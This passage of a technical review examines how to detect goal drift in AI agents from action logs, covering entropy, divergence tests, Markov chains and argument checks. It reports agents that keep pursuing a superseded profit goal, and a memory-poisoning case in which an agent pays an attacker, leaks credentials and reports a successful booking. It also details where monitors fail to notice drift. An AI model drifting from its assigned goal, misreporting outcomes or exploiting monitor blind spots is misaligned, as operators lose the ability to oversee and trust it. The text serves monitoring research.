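| Buy stock | 4 | ordered two solar and two oil stocks |
| Help coworker | 1 | answered a question about market data |
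| End quarter | 1 | moved on |

The tool entropy of these eight calls is 2 bits. If the agent had bought only the two solar stocks, it would have made six calls with an entropy of 2.25 bits. But if it had bought only two of the high-emission stocks on offer, the entropy would also have been 2.25 bits. The number of purchases affects the figure, but the choice between clean and polluting companies does not. (The two oil stocks turned out to be unavailable that quarter, so those orders failed.)

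In Menon and colleagues' emergency-room simulation, the agent has only two tools. One places a patient at a position in the queue, and the other ends the time step. The drift score is the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the number that could be. For example, with two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs could be in the wrong order, so if one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured ones, drift is 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that sorts by severity uses the same two tools as one that sorts by insurance, but the position numbers differ.

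The claim that drifted agents can leave an unchanged record of tool names is an inference from the tool lists and sample transcripts. Neither group's drift score counts calls by tool. Both groups have released their code, so someone could rerun the simulations and count the calls to each tool. The counts might reveal indirect effects, such as agents under pressure trading less often or answering more emails. Whoever does the counting would also have to allow for events in the simulation, since about once every five quarters management announces that no investments are available and the buying tool disappears.

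Some other kinds of drift would be easier to detect from tool names. If the email assistant starts editing Omar's budget, it probably needs a tool it has not used before. The two goals in the trading simulation share almost all their tools, so the simulation may make drift look harder to detect this way than it often is. But the coding agent that strays into forbidden directories uses the same editing tool throughout, and only the file paths change.

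### Drift by leaving things undone

An agent can also depart from its goal by failing to act. After the switch from profit to low emissions, the trading agent should sell the polluting stocks it bought earlier. Arike and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks minus the same share in the baseline run. Across models and conditions, this score was higher than the one for purchases. Without pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of its old holdings the longer it had spent seeking profit.

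The agent in the sample quarter held about $348 million in seven high-emission companies and sold none of them. Menon and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models that continued GPT-4o mini's runs. These models consistently put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

A sale that never happens leaves no entry in the log. Someone who knows that the agent should have sold can notice the omission, but a monitor that only compares the agent with its own past has no basis for expecting a sale. It may even flag the faithful agent instead of the drifting one. In an invented example, an agent in each quarter of the profit phase checks the fund's assets, views its portfolio, buys two stocks, helps a coworker and ends the quarter, for an entropy of 2.25 bits. When the goal switches, a faithful agent also makes seven sales, and its entropy falls to 2.03 bits. A drifting agent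 keeps to its old routine and stays at 2.25. The tests with a switch or a rewritten goal have the same pattern, because the faithful agent has to change its behavior while the drifting agent continues as before.

After Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 both consistently kept pursuing profit. An alarm for changed behaviour would more likely have flagged the models that complied with the new goal than these two.

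### Many goals fit the same actions

Recording the arguments would remove some of these blind spots, but even a complete record of actions does not determine a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions and has to guess both the reward function and the planner.

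Suppose a trading agent always buys the stock with the lowest growth forecast, which also happens to have the lowest emissions. It may be pursuing low emissions competently, pursuing profit very badly, or following a fixed rule with no aim at all. All three explanations predict the same purchases. More generally, the planners that fit observed behaviour include one that optimises exactly the opposite of the true reward, according to a conference reviewer's summary of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

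Watching the agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a reasonable preference for simplicity also cannot separate the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. They argue that doing so requires an assumption about the agent that observation alone cannot supply. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the same paper, compares the situation to two scientific theories that make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. Two explanations that predict the same actions are equally useful for forecasting what an agent will do next, but deciding whether the agent has gone wrong depends heavily on which one is true.

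In the drift experiments, after a switch to profit, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and identified two low-growth stocks as candidates for sale. It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues count this as a form of drift, since the prompt told the agent to use all its funds. But an agent that had the right goal and misunderstood what it was allowed to do could have made the same purchases and kept the same holdings. For some models, an explicit instruction to include existing holdings reduced the drift score. GPT-5-mini improved most and then kept consistently to the goal, so part of its apparent drift was probably confusion about the instructions.

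Researchers in these experiments avoid the general problem by supplying the missing assumptions. They choose the goal themselves, and Arike and colleagues use the baseline run to estimate how well the agent can pursue it. They also ask agents at the end to state their goals, and the answers largely agree with the drift scores. An action log normally contains neither the baseline nor the answers. The operator of a deployed agent does know the assigned goal, so they only have to determine whether the agent's actions still serve it, which is easier than inferring what the agent wants. But this still requires comparing the actions with the goal, which a measure of diversity does not do.

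### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to make the comparison. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), tests how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's choices. It considers agents at every level of success at that goal which are otherwise as random as possible, and picks the one that best predicts the real agent. For a single decision d in a situation s with n options, the score is

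MEG = average of [ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where m is the probability that the best-fitting model assigns to the choice the agent made. Subtracting ln(1/n) sets the score of pure guessing to zero. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, the score is 0.69. The definition gives scores for other mice too, which can be compared with the entropy of their left and right moves.

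| Mouse | Finds the cheese | Action entropy | MEG for "get the cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 bit | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese four times in five | 80% | 1 bit | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 1 bit | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |

The first four mice have the same action entropy because each goes left half the time and right half the time. They differ in how their moves relate to the position of the cheese, which a log of moves alone omits. Even MEG gives the same score to the mouse that seeks the cheese and the one that avoids it, since both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance. With that change, an agent that drifted to the opposite of its assigned goal would go from a large positive score to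 a large negative one.

Applying this to a deployed agent would be difficult. The calculation requires trying out different policies in the agent's environment, so past logs are not enough, and it may take too much computation for complex tasks. The result also depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. If the analyst tests whether an agent aims to produce exactly the actions it produced, any agent that never varies its choices gets the maximum score. Making a goal easier can also lower the score. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best possible agent scored lower for its actual goal, because more routes would have succeeded and success was weaker evidence of intent.

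In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard find conceptual and technical problems with this definition and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. If they are right, the log may contain no fact about which goal an agent is pursuing, but an operator could still check whether the agent bought the stocks it was told to buy.

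### A wrong goal or no steady goal

So far the worry has been an agent that consistently pursues the wrong thing. An agent can also fail in a different way on every attempt, without pursuing anything in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

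Bias is the part of the error that recurs from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a coding agent has to write a fix that passes two tests. Agent A always passes the first test and always fails the second. Agent B has a 50% chance of passing each test. Both fail half the tests on average, but A's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. B's error of 0.5 is 0.25 bias and 0.25 variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

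Hägele and colleagues applied this to science and general-knowledge questions, safety questions and the software issues in SWE-bench. The incoherent share of models' errors grew when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same SWE-bench issue, those with more actions than the median were more incoherent than those with fewer, although both groups scored about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers expect the failures of advanced systems on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

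The formula and the choice of tasks both limit what the measure implies about drift. If an agent passes a single test 95% of the time, the formula gives an incoherence of 0.95, so rare failures count as incoherent almost by definition. This affects comparisons between weak and strong models, but it does not explain the difference between long and short attempts, which had similar scores. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate where such a mismatch exists.

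The distinction between a stable wrong goal and incoherence matters for an entropy alarm because the two faults should leave different records. An agent with a stable wrong goal may act very consistently. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal mid-run, models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one perfectly. An incoherent agent would probably leave more varied records across repeated runs, so a rise in diversity would be a better sign of incoherence than of a wrong goal. This too is an inference, since Hägele and colleagues measured variation in results, and agents can reach the same result by different actions.

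### What randomness and difficulty do to entropy

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether agents with more varied actions are also better controlled by the information that should decide those actions. One agent had a memory, a description of its own state, a set of reasons and the ability to veto an action. A comparison agent had none of these and chose its words with more randomness. Over 74,352 model calls, the comparison agent had higher action entropy on all seven collections of prompts, but it did not reproduce the first agent's sensitivity to reasons and vetoes. Because the agents differed in both their components and their randomness, the comparison cannot show the effect of randomness alone.

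In a more relevant test, Jia compared the structured agent with a control that drew its actions at random from the structured agent's overall frequencies, without seeing the information that should have decided each case. The two therefore had the same expected mix of actions, but the structured agent was more accurate in 236 of 240 comparisons, by an average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jia brought the entropies of two such agents to within 0.02 bits of each other. The agent that saw the information was right 90% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the other.

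These results agree with the example of the mice in that agents can be equally diverse while only one of them responds to the situation. The evidence is limited because Jia's attempts to match entropy closely in the larger experiments mostly failed, and the agents in the accuracy tests chose from six fixed codes instead of using real tools.

Entropy can also rise while the goal stays the same. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the same goal in every grid maze, to reach a marked square. They varied the width of the grid from 7 to 15 squares and the density of walls from none to a full maze, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. They calculated entropy from the directions the agent took at each position across those runs. Entropy rose with both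 grid size and wall density, and the share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues used probes of the model's internal activations to reconstruct a rough map of where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on that map. These errors seem consistent with pursuing the original goal using an inaccurate map, but an observer with only the log could mistake them for goal drift.

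When the researchers left a key in a maze that had no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The agent still reached the marked square in 98.9% of runs, so checking only for success would have missed nearly all of these detours.

The researchers also tested changing the destination without making the maze harder. They swapped the agent's starting point with the goal square, so that the best route ran backwards through the same maze. Every step to the right became a step to the left, and the whole log changed. None of their measures, including entropy, differed significantly from those on the original mazes.

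## Why diversity can stay the same when the mix of actions changes

As the reversed mazes suggest, the mix of an agent's actions can change while its entropy stays the same, because entropy depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which tool has which share. This is a problem for the second premise, which requires a changed goal to make the agent's calls either more concentrated or more evenly spread.

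### Swapping reads for sends

The agent in the earlier example made 20 calls: 10 reads, 5 searches, 3 writes and 2 sends. If it makes 2 reads, 5 searches, 3 writes and 10 sends a week later, half its calls are now sends instead of reads, but its entropy is still 1.74 bits.

1. Each tool adds −p log₂ p to the entropy. This amount depends only on the tool's share p, so any tool with half the calls adds 0.50 bits and any tool with a tenth of them adds 0.33.
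2. In the first week, read adds 0.50 bits and send adds 0.33. In the second week, read adds 0.33 and send adds 0.50. Search and write add the same as before.
3. The order in which one adds numbers does not affect their sum, so the total stays the same.

All 24 ways of assigning these four shares to four tools give 1.74 bits. Conditional entropy and trajectory entropy have the same weakness, since neither changes if someone swaps two tool names throughout the log.

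Entropy can also stay the same when the sizes of the shares change. An agent that divides its calls evenly among four tools has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does an agent that makes half its calls with one tool and an eighth with each of four others.

An agent's true tool entropy cannot change unless its shares change, so comparing the shares directly can in principle detect anything that tool entropy can. Entropy is more convenient, however, because it is a single number that an operator can compare across agents with different tools.

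### A simulated agent that moves to riskier tools

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated a less tidy case. The simulated agent has six tools, each with a risk rating between 0 and 1 that Fernandez assigned in advance. It starts with a 75% chance of choosing a safe tool, 20% for a mid-risk tool and 5% for a risky one. From step 50 the chances shift steadily, until by step 300 they are 15%, 75% and 10%. Fernandez published the tool shares for the first and last 50 steps, which correspond to these counts:

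| Tool | Risk rating | Steps 0–49 | Steps 250–299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe_read | 0.10 | 18 | 8 |
| safe_query | 0.10 | 18 | 5 |
| moderate_write | 0.50 | 7 | 16 |
| moderate_send | 0.60 | 3 | 19 |
| risky_execute | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |
| risky_delegate | 0.90 | 2 | 0 |

The safe tools fall from 72% of calls to 26%, and the mid-risk tools rise from 20% to 70%. Fernandez does not report entropies, but entropy calculated from the published shares is 2.07 bits for the first stretch and 2.00 bits for the last.

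Diversity depends only on the sizes of the shares, regardless of which tools they belong to. Sorted by size, the shares are 36, 36, 14, 6, 4 and 4% in the first stretch and 38, 32, 16, 10, 4 and 0% in the last. These sets are similar even though the agent has nearly swapped its safe tools for its mid-risk ones.

With 50 calls in each stretch, the standard error of the difference in entropy is roughly 0.19 bits, so a fall of 0.07 bits could easily be due to chance. Even the direction of the change is probably due to chance. When calls are grouped by risk class, the probabilities that Fernandez programmed would raise entropy slightly, from 0.99 to 1.05 bits, but entropy in the sampled calls fell from 1.10 to 1.05 bits.

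Entropy would do better on another of Fernandez's scenarios, in which the chances shift to 20% safe, 60% mid-risk and 20% risky, and the programmed entropy by risk class rises from 0.99 to 1.37 bits. So whether entropy changes when an agent moves towards riskier tools depends on how evenly the agent spreads its calls afterwards.

A cruder statistic, the average risk rating of the calls, easily detects the first scenario. It rises from 0.25 to 0.45 because it depends on which tools the agent used. (Fernandez gives 0.35 for the last stretch, which fits an average over all 300 steps better than one over the last 50.) Using this statistic requires someone to rate every tool accurately in advance.

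### What the theorem proves

Fernandez uses the simulation to illustrate a theorem about rule checkers, programs that compare each action with a fixed list of prohibitions. Such a checker outputs only whether a run contains a violation. But an operator may also expect something of the run as a whole, for example that most calls use safe tools. The proof takes two runs that break no rules, only one of which meets this expectation. The checker gives both runs the same result, so no calculation based only on that result can tell them apart.

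The theorem holds only if the operator's expectations are narrower than the rules, and the proof assumes this without argument. If every run without a violation counted as acceptable, the verdict would be enough to tell whether a run was acceptable. The simulation adds little support. Fernandez reports zero violations throughout, but no violation was possible because the two forbidden tools are not among the six that the agent can use. The simulated agent also picks its tools at random from set probabilities, with no language model involved.

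The agent that swaps reads for sends also has exactly the same entropy in both weeks, so no threshold or trend line computed from tool entropy can tell the weeks apart. Doing so requires the names of the tools and a baseline.

### Comparing shares with a baseline

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how surprising the new calls are to someone who expects the old shares. If p is a tool's share in the baseline and q is its share in the new calls, then

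KL(new, old) = Σ q log₂(q / p)

KL(new, old) is zero when each action has the same share in both stretches. In Fernandez's example it is 1.02 bits, but KL(old, new) is infinite. The agent called risky_delegate twice in the first stretch and never in the last, so the formula divides by zero.

A tool that the agent has never used before causes the same problem in KL(new, old). An agent will use a new but harmless tool at some point, and this gives the same infinite score as a sudden first call to "delete_database", for which an infinite score is arguably appropriate. Analysts often replace the zero with a small positive share, but the result then depends heavily on the share they choose. If one call in 50 goes to a new tool, that tool adds 0.09 bits when the assumed old share is 0.1%, and 0.29 bits when it is one in a million.

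Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids dividing by zero by comparing both sets of shares with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(new, average) + ½ KL(old, average)

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it lies between 0 and 1 bit. It equals the entropy of the average shares minus the average of the two entropies. In the example, the average shares have an entropy of 2.26 bits and the entropies of the two halves average 2.04 bits, so the divergence is 0.22 bits. The pooled log is more diverse than either half because the mix of tools differs between them. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) reports JS divergence alongside total uncertainty because the content of a distribution can shift while the uncertainty stays stable.

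JS divergence stays finite when the agent uses a tool that is absent from the baseline, and that tool adds half its share of current calls, in bits. If one call in 50 goes to "delete_database", the tool adds only 0.01 bits, which makes a single alarming call look negligible. A list of tools that the agent has never used before would show such a call more clearly.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones:

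PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, in nats. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes it as a standard industry tool for monitoring language models. A tool that appears in only one of the two samples makes the PSI infinite. Ba (2026) notes in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that this is commonly fixed by setting the infinite term to zero or merging categories. Setting the term to zero discards the evidence that the agent has a new habit. Merging Fernandez's two risky tools gives a PSI of 1.26.

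None of these measures shows whether a change is an improvement. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about JS divergence. If the simulated agent had started with the mid-risk tools and moved to the safe ones, the JS divergence would still be 0.22 bits.

Divergence scores also depend on the operator's choice of baseline. Fernandez compares a baseline frozen at the start with one that follows the agent's recent history. Against the moving baseline, the divergence rose to 0.39 at step 261, then fell to 0.27 by the end as drifted behaviour entered the baseline, even though the agent had not returned to its earlier behaviour. A slow enough drift might never produce a high score against a moving baseline, although in this simulation the score was still substantial at the end.

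### When a divergence is more than noise

Two samples from an agent that has not changed will almost never have identical shares of each action. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) notes that, for signals in general, chance fluctuations produce a small divergence even between two sequences with the same statistical properties. An analyst therefore has to know how large a divergence chance would produce before interpreting a divergence of 0.22 bits.

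The G-test answers this. For two samples with the same number of calls, the statistic is

G = 2 × (total number of calls) × (JS divergence in nats)

If both samples come from the same mix of K tools, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For six tools, G exceeds 11.07 about 5% of the time when the mix has not changed.

Fernandez's example has 100 calls and a divergence of 0.156 nats (0.22 bits), so G is about 31. Chance alone would produce a G that high in only about one in 100,000 comparisons. The entropy of the same calls changed by less than half a standard error.

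The chi-squared approximation needs enough data in each category. Ba cites the rule of thumb that every expected count should be at least 5, and the expected counts for the two risky tools are lower than that. Without these tools, G is 28 against a threshold of 7.81, so the conclusion does not depend on them.

If the same shares came from about 10 calls in each stretch, G would be about 6 and the test would miss the change. The table gives the approximate JS divergence that an unchanged agent with six tools would show, and the divergence needed for significance. The figures for 10 calls are the least accurate.

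| Calls in each sample | Average divergence from chance alone | Divergence needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 50 | 0.036 bits | 0.080 bits |
| 500 | 0.0036 bits | 0.0080 bits |

A divergence of 0.22 bits is therefore close to what chance produces with 10 calls in each sample, but overwhelming evidence of change with 500. For this agent, about 18 calls in each sample would be just enough to detect the change. Many agent runs have fewer calls than that, so an operator would have to pool several runs to detect even a change this large. Small samples also bias estimates of entropy itself.

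The table also helps interpret Fernandez's own JS figures of 0.150 for the first stretch and 0.243 for the last. Each compares its stretch with a separate baseline, so they do not contradict the 0.22 bits between the two stretches. But 0.150 is high for a stretch in which nothing had changed, since chance would give about 0.025 nats. The software may be reporting the JS distance, which is the square root of the divergence, and the square root of 0.025 is 0.16. Confusing the two measures would lead a reader to badly misjudge the size of a change. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) prefers the distance because, unlike the divergence, it is a true metric.

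If the baseline is long enough to treat its shares as exact, the formula for G changes to 8 × (number of new calls) × (JS in nats), according to Ba. Using this formula for two equal samples would give twice the correct value. Ba simulated the corresponding mistake with PSI for five categories, and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 32%.

A permutation test needs no such formula. The analyst pools the calls, randomly relabels them "before" and "after" many times, and counts how often the relabelled samples differ at least as much as the original ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used 20,000 such relabellings to test whether models' answers changed under group pressure.

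Searching for the moment of change requires a further correction, because the largest of many divergence values tends to be high even by chance. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* applies this correction when it uses JS divergence to divide DNA into segments with different compositions, choosing the cut with the largest divergence. If a search amounts to ten independent tests at the 5% level, it gives at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. An investigator who scans a log for the point where an agent went wrong needs the same correction.

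Repeated monitoring also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ba calculates that 52 weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance of producing at least one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors language models' decisions in windows of 50 and uses simulation to set its alarm level so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm at any point.

### Fixed cut-offs

Many users of PSI skip the test and apply a rule of thumb, under which a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means action is needed. Ba objects that these cut-offs were not derived statistically. They ignore the number of categories and the sample sizes, both of which affect the PSI value that chance alone produces. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports the same criticism from credit scoring.

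The rule of thumb for PSI can give false alarms with small samples and miss real changes with large ones. With ten categories and 100 observations in each sample, the calibrated 5% threshold is 0.338, so an unchanged system will often exceed 0.25. For an agent with six tools and 50 calls in each sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.20, which the rule would classify as moderate change. With ten categories and 1,000 observations in each sample, the calibrated threshold falls to 0.034, so a statistically significant change can still be far below 0.25.

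Ba illustrates a missed change with a banking chatbot that receives 5,000 requests in each of two weeks. Questions about account balances rise from 25% to 33% of the total, and three other categories shrink. The PSI is 0.036, which counts as little change under the usual rule of thumb, but the calibrated statistic is about 90, well above the threshold of 9.49. Ba concludes that the rule of thumb is misleading. That is fair if the question is whether anything changed, but Ba also describes this drift as small and not an emergency, which is roughly what "little change" means. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so an operator needs to test for change and also decide how large a change matters.

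Fixed thresholds for JS divergence can also go wrong. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, uses JS divergence to monitor the scores that its automated judges give, and suspends a judge when the divergence exceeds 0.877. The paper says that this threshold was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions, but does not give the unit alongside the formula. In nats, JS divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so no judge would ever be suspended. In bits, a judge would be suspended only if its old and new scores were almost completely different. Fernandez's agent, at 0.22 bits, would be far below the threshold.

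### Calls in a run depend on each other

The G-test assumes that each call is independent of the others. That is true of Fernandez's simulated calls, but real calls depend on the ones before them. In Jia and Li's logs, for example, "look_around" followed the sequence "focus_on", "wait" 55.7% of the time.

This usually makes the test overstate the evidence. If a fault in the logging software recorded every call twice, the shares would stay the same but the number of calls would double, raising G from 31 to 62 without adding any information. An agent that works in bursts causes a milder version of this problem. If it decides to check a folder and then makes ten reads, those ten calls reflect one decision. If each stretch of 50 calls contained only as much information as 15 independent ones, the corrected G would be about 9, below the threshold.

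Dependence can also make counts vary less than they would with independent draws. For example, an agent that strictly alternates between two tools will have almost equal counts in every stretch. But agents that read files or retry failed commands probably do similar work in bursts more often than they alternate. A sensible precaution is to treat the run as the unit, for example by relabelling whole runs instead of single calls in the permutation test. The number of runs then limits how small a change the test can detect.

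### Profiles of order

Since calls depend on each other, their order contains information that counts leave out. A simple way to use it is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each call depends only on the call before. From past logs, the analyst estimates how often each tool follows each other tool. The probability of a new run is then

P(run) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | aₙ₋₁)

where a₁ is the first call and P(a₂ | a₁) is the chance that a₂ follows it. An unusually low probability for a run of that length is a reason to look at it.

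Suppose an agent has to request approval before each payment. In its past logs, 95% of runs begin with a request, and after each call the agent switches to the other tool 90% of the time. Here are three possible runs, each with four requests and four payments.

| Order of calls | Entropy | Probability under the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| request, pay, repeated four times | 1 bit | 0.45 |
| four payments, then four requests | 1 bit | 0.000000045 |
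| pay, request, repeated four times | 1 bit | 0.024 |

These runs have identical action counts, so the JS divergence between any two of them is zero. But under the chain, the second run is ten million times less likely than the first. An agent that makes all its payments before asking for approval would stand out clearly.

The third run is harder to interpret because the tool names don't show whether each approval request refers to the payment before it or the one after it. The invoice numbers would show this, but they are in the arguments. The agent may be paying every time and then asking for approval, which would be a serious breach. Under the Markov chain, however, the run's only unusual feature is its first call, so it is only 19 times less likely than the normal run.

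*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a procedure for fitting such chains to agents' logs, though to estimate reliability rather than to detect drift. The procedure groups steps into states, counts the transitions between them, and adds one to every count so that a transition missing from past logs gets a small probability instead of zero. It also checks whether a chain in which the next state depends on the previous two fits enough better to justify the extra parameters. The paper validates the method only on controlled traces and leaves raw logs from standard agent benchmarks for later work.

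As with conditional entropy, the main practical difficulty is sparse data. Six tools have 36 possible transitions, but a stretch of 50 calls contains only 49 transitions. The problem is much worse with larger toolsets. *SkillGraph* (2026) built a transition table from 49,831 successful runs using 4,988 different tools and found 39,034 distinct transitions, about 0.16% of the nearly 25 million possible pairs. Most of the missing pairs probably make no sense, but a monitor cannot easily tell a suspicious new transition from a legitimate one that did not appear in earlier runs. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a state in its transition map only if the agents visited it at least 20 times. With 20 visits, an estimated probability of 50% still has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

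One option is to use fewer states. *SafetyDrift* (2026) classifies each step by risk, on five levels from safe to violated, and estimates the probabilities of moving between levels from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs. An agent in the safe state had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step and a 32% chance of moving to mild risk. From mild risk, it had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. With only 25 probabilities to estimate, there is more data for each, and the states describe how risky a step is, which tool names don't. But someone has to determine the risk level of each step, which depends partly on what data the agent has been exposed to.

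### When only the arguments change

Tool shares and transitions both stay the same if the agent makes its usual calls in the usual order but with different arguments, as a drifting trading agent could. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five stored memories before it searches for flights and pays. One memory looks routine but contains a payment address that an attacker controls. The agent uses the address, leaks the customer's credentials and reports a successful booking. A log of tool names would presumably show an ordinary booking.

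Pan and colleagues therefore record changes in arguments separately from changes in tool choice and call order. To measure each change, they replay the run from the same point with one memory neutralised and see how the agent's next action differs. This isolates the cause, but it needs an extra replay for every memory, which is too slow for live monitoring. So they use the replays to train a faster model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts.

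Rath's proposed stability index combines a chi-squared statistic for tool counts, an edit distance for the order of calls, and the KL divergence of argument values. These are only three of its 12 components, and each has a weight of about 0.083 in an index that runs from 0 to 1. If the argument component fell to zero and all the others stayed perfect, the index would drop to about 0.92. The alarm goes off below 0.75. Even if all three tool components fell to zero, an otherwise perfect index would be exactly 0.75 and would not trigger the alarm.

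Comparing argument values statistically is also harder than comparing tools, because many values are new every time. Almost every booking has a new passenger name and date, so a payment address isn't unusual just because it is new. The origin of a value may be more informative. Jia and Li traced arguments back to earlier calls and found that 44.8% of the targets in "use" commands came from the source named in a "move" command. A monitor could similarly check whether a payment address came from the airline's own system or from a stored memory. It would need the arguments and the tools' outputs, and many logs contain neither.

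## What low and high diversity have been found to predict

The mix of an agent's actions can change for many harmless reasons, so several groups have compared measures of diversity with outcomes they could check. In most of these studies, the bad outcome was getting stuck or giving a wrong answer, and no group labelled runs by whether the agent's goal had changed. The results are therefore evidence about failure, and they apply to goal drift only if drifting agents produce the same kind of action record as failing ones.

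### Loops

Repetition should be the easiest behavior for a diversity measure to detect. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a tool call that has the same arguments as an earlier call and returns the same observation, and so adds no information. In one run, an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find unvisited servers and another to mark a server as visited. The agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, and each search returned the same coordinates.

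*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, reports that loops build up gradually in terminal agents, which work through a computer's command line. They calculate each action's entropy from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, so entropy is low when the model was nearly certain what to write. Entropy departs from its normal course tens to hundreds of turns before the agent starts to repeat itself. Like policy entropy, this measure can't be calculated from an ordinary action log alone.

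Duan and colleagues turn this into an alarm by using the Mann-Whitney U test to compare a sliding window of recent entropies with a baseline from behaviour without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent value is lower. If the baseline values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the recent values are 0.65, 0.4 and 0.3, the recent value is lower in 10 of the 12 pairs, compared with an average of 6 if nothing had changed. With so few values, chance alone would produce a count of 10 or more about 11% of the time. A longer window makes the test more sensitive, but neighbouring actions in a run tend to be alike, so the test can overstate the evidence in the same way as the G-test.

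A useful warning must also be rare in runs that never loop. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured token entropy while Qwen and Gemma models worked on hard mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the run ended with a correct or a wrong answer, so a fall may only mean that the agent has just learned something.

Loops may also start differently in other settings. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy in models' written reasoning collapses to near zero at the moment repetition begins. Both results may be right, since a chain of reasoning differs from a series of commands, but an operator should not assume that a long warning will precede every loop.

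Duan and colleagues also tested two ways to prevent loops. One raised the randomness of the model's choices when needed, and the other summarised the run so far. With added randomness, the share of runs that looped fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for one model and from 13.7% to 8.2% for another, so greater diversity prevented some loops but most remained. Summaries reduced loops slightly less but preserved accuracy better in strong models.

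An operator who has only tool names would miss many loops and could mistake useful work for a loop. The server-counting agent's three searches have a tool entropy of zero, but so does the work of an agent that reads twenty different files for good reason. An agent stuck in a cycle of four tools has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four tools. Comparing calls directly, as *DeLoop* does, avoids both errors, but the log must include arguments and observations.

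Loops account for a large share of some agents' failures. *SkillDAG* (2026) examined 46 failures in 140 runs of the model MiniMax-M2.7 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In 32 of them, the agent kept trying actions that returned "Nothing happens", most often because the object it needed was in another room. These failures are not examples of goal drift.

Stronger models generally loop less. *TIDE* (2026) measured the share of actions that 17 models spent repeating a cycle that had just returned them to the same state. In FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the share was 63.3% for Mistral-7B. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most 0.2% in all five environments tested, but gpt-oss-120b spent over 9% of its actions on such repetition in two environments. A loop detector would have found almost nothing in the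 best models, and few loops did not guarantee good performance.

### High tool entropy as a warning sign

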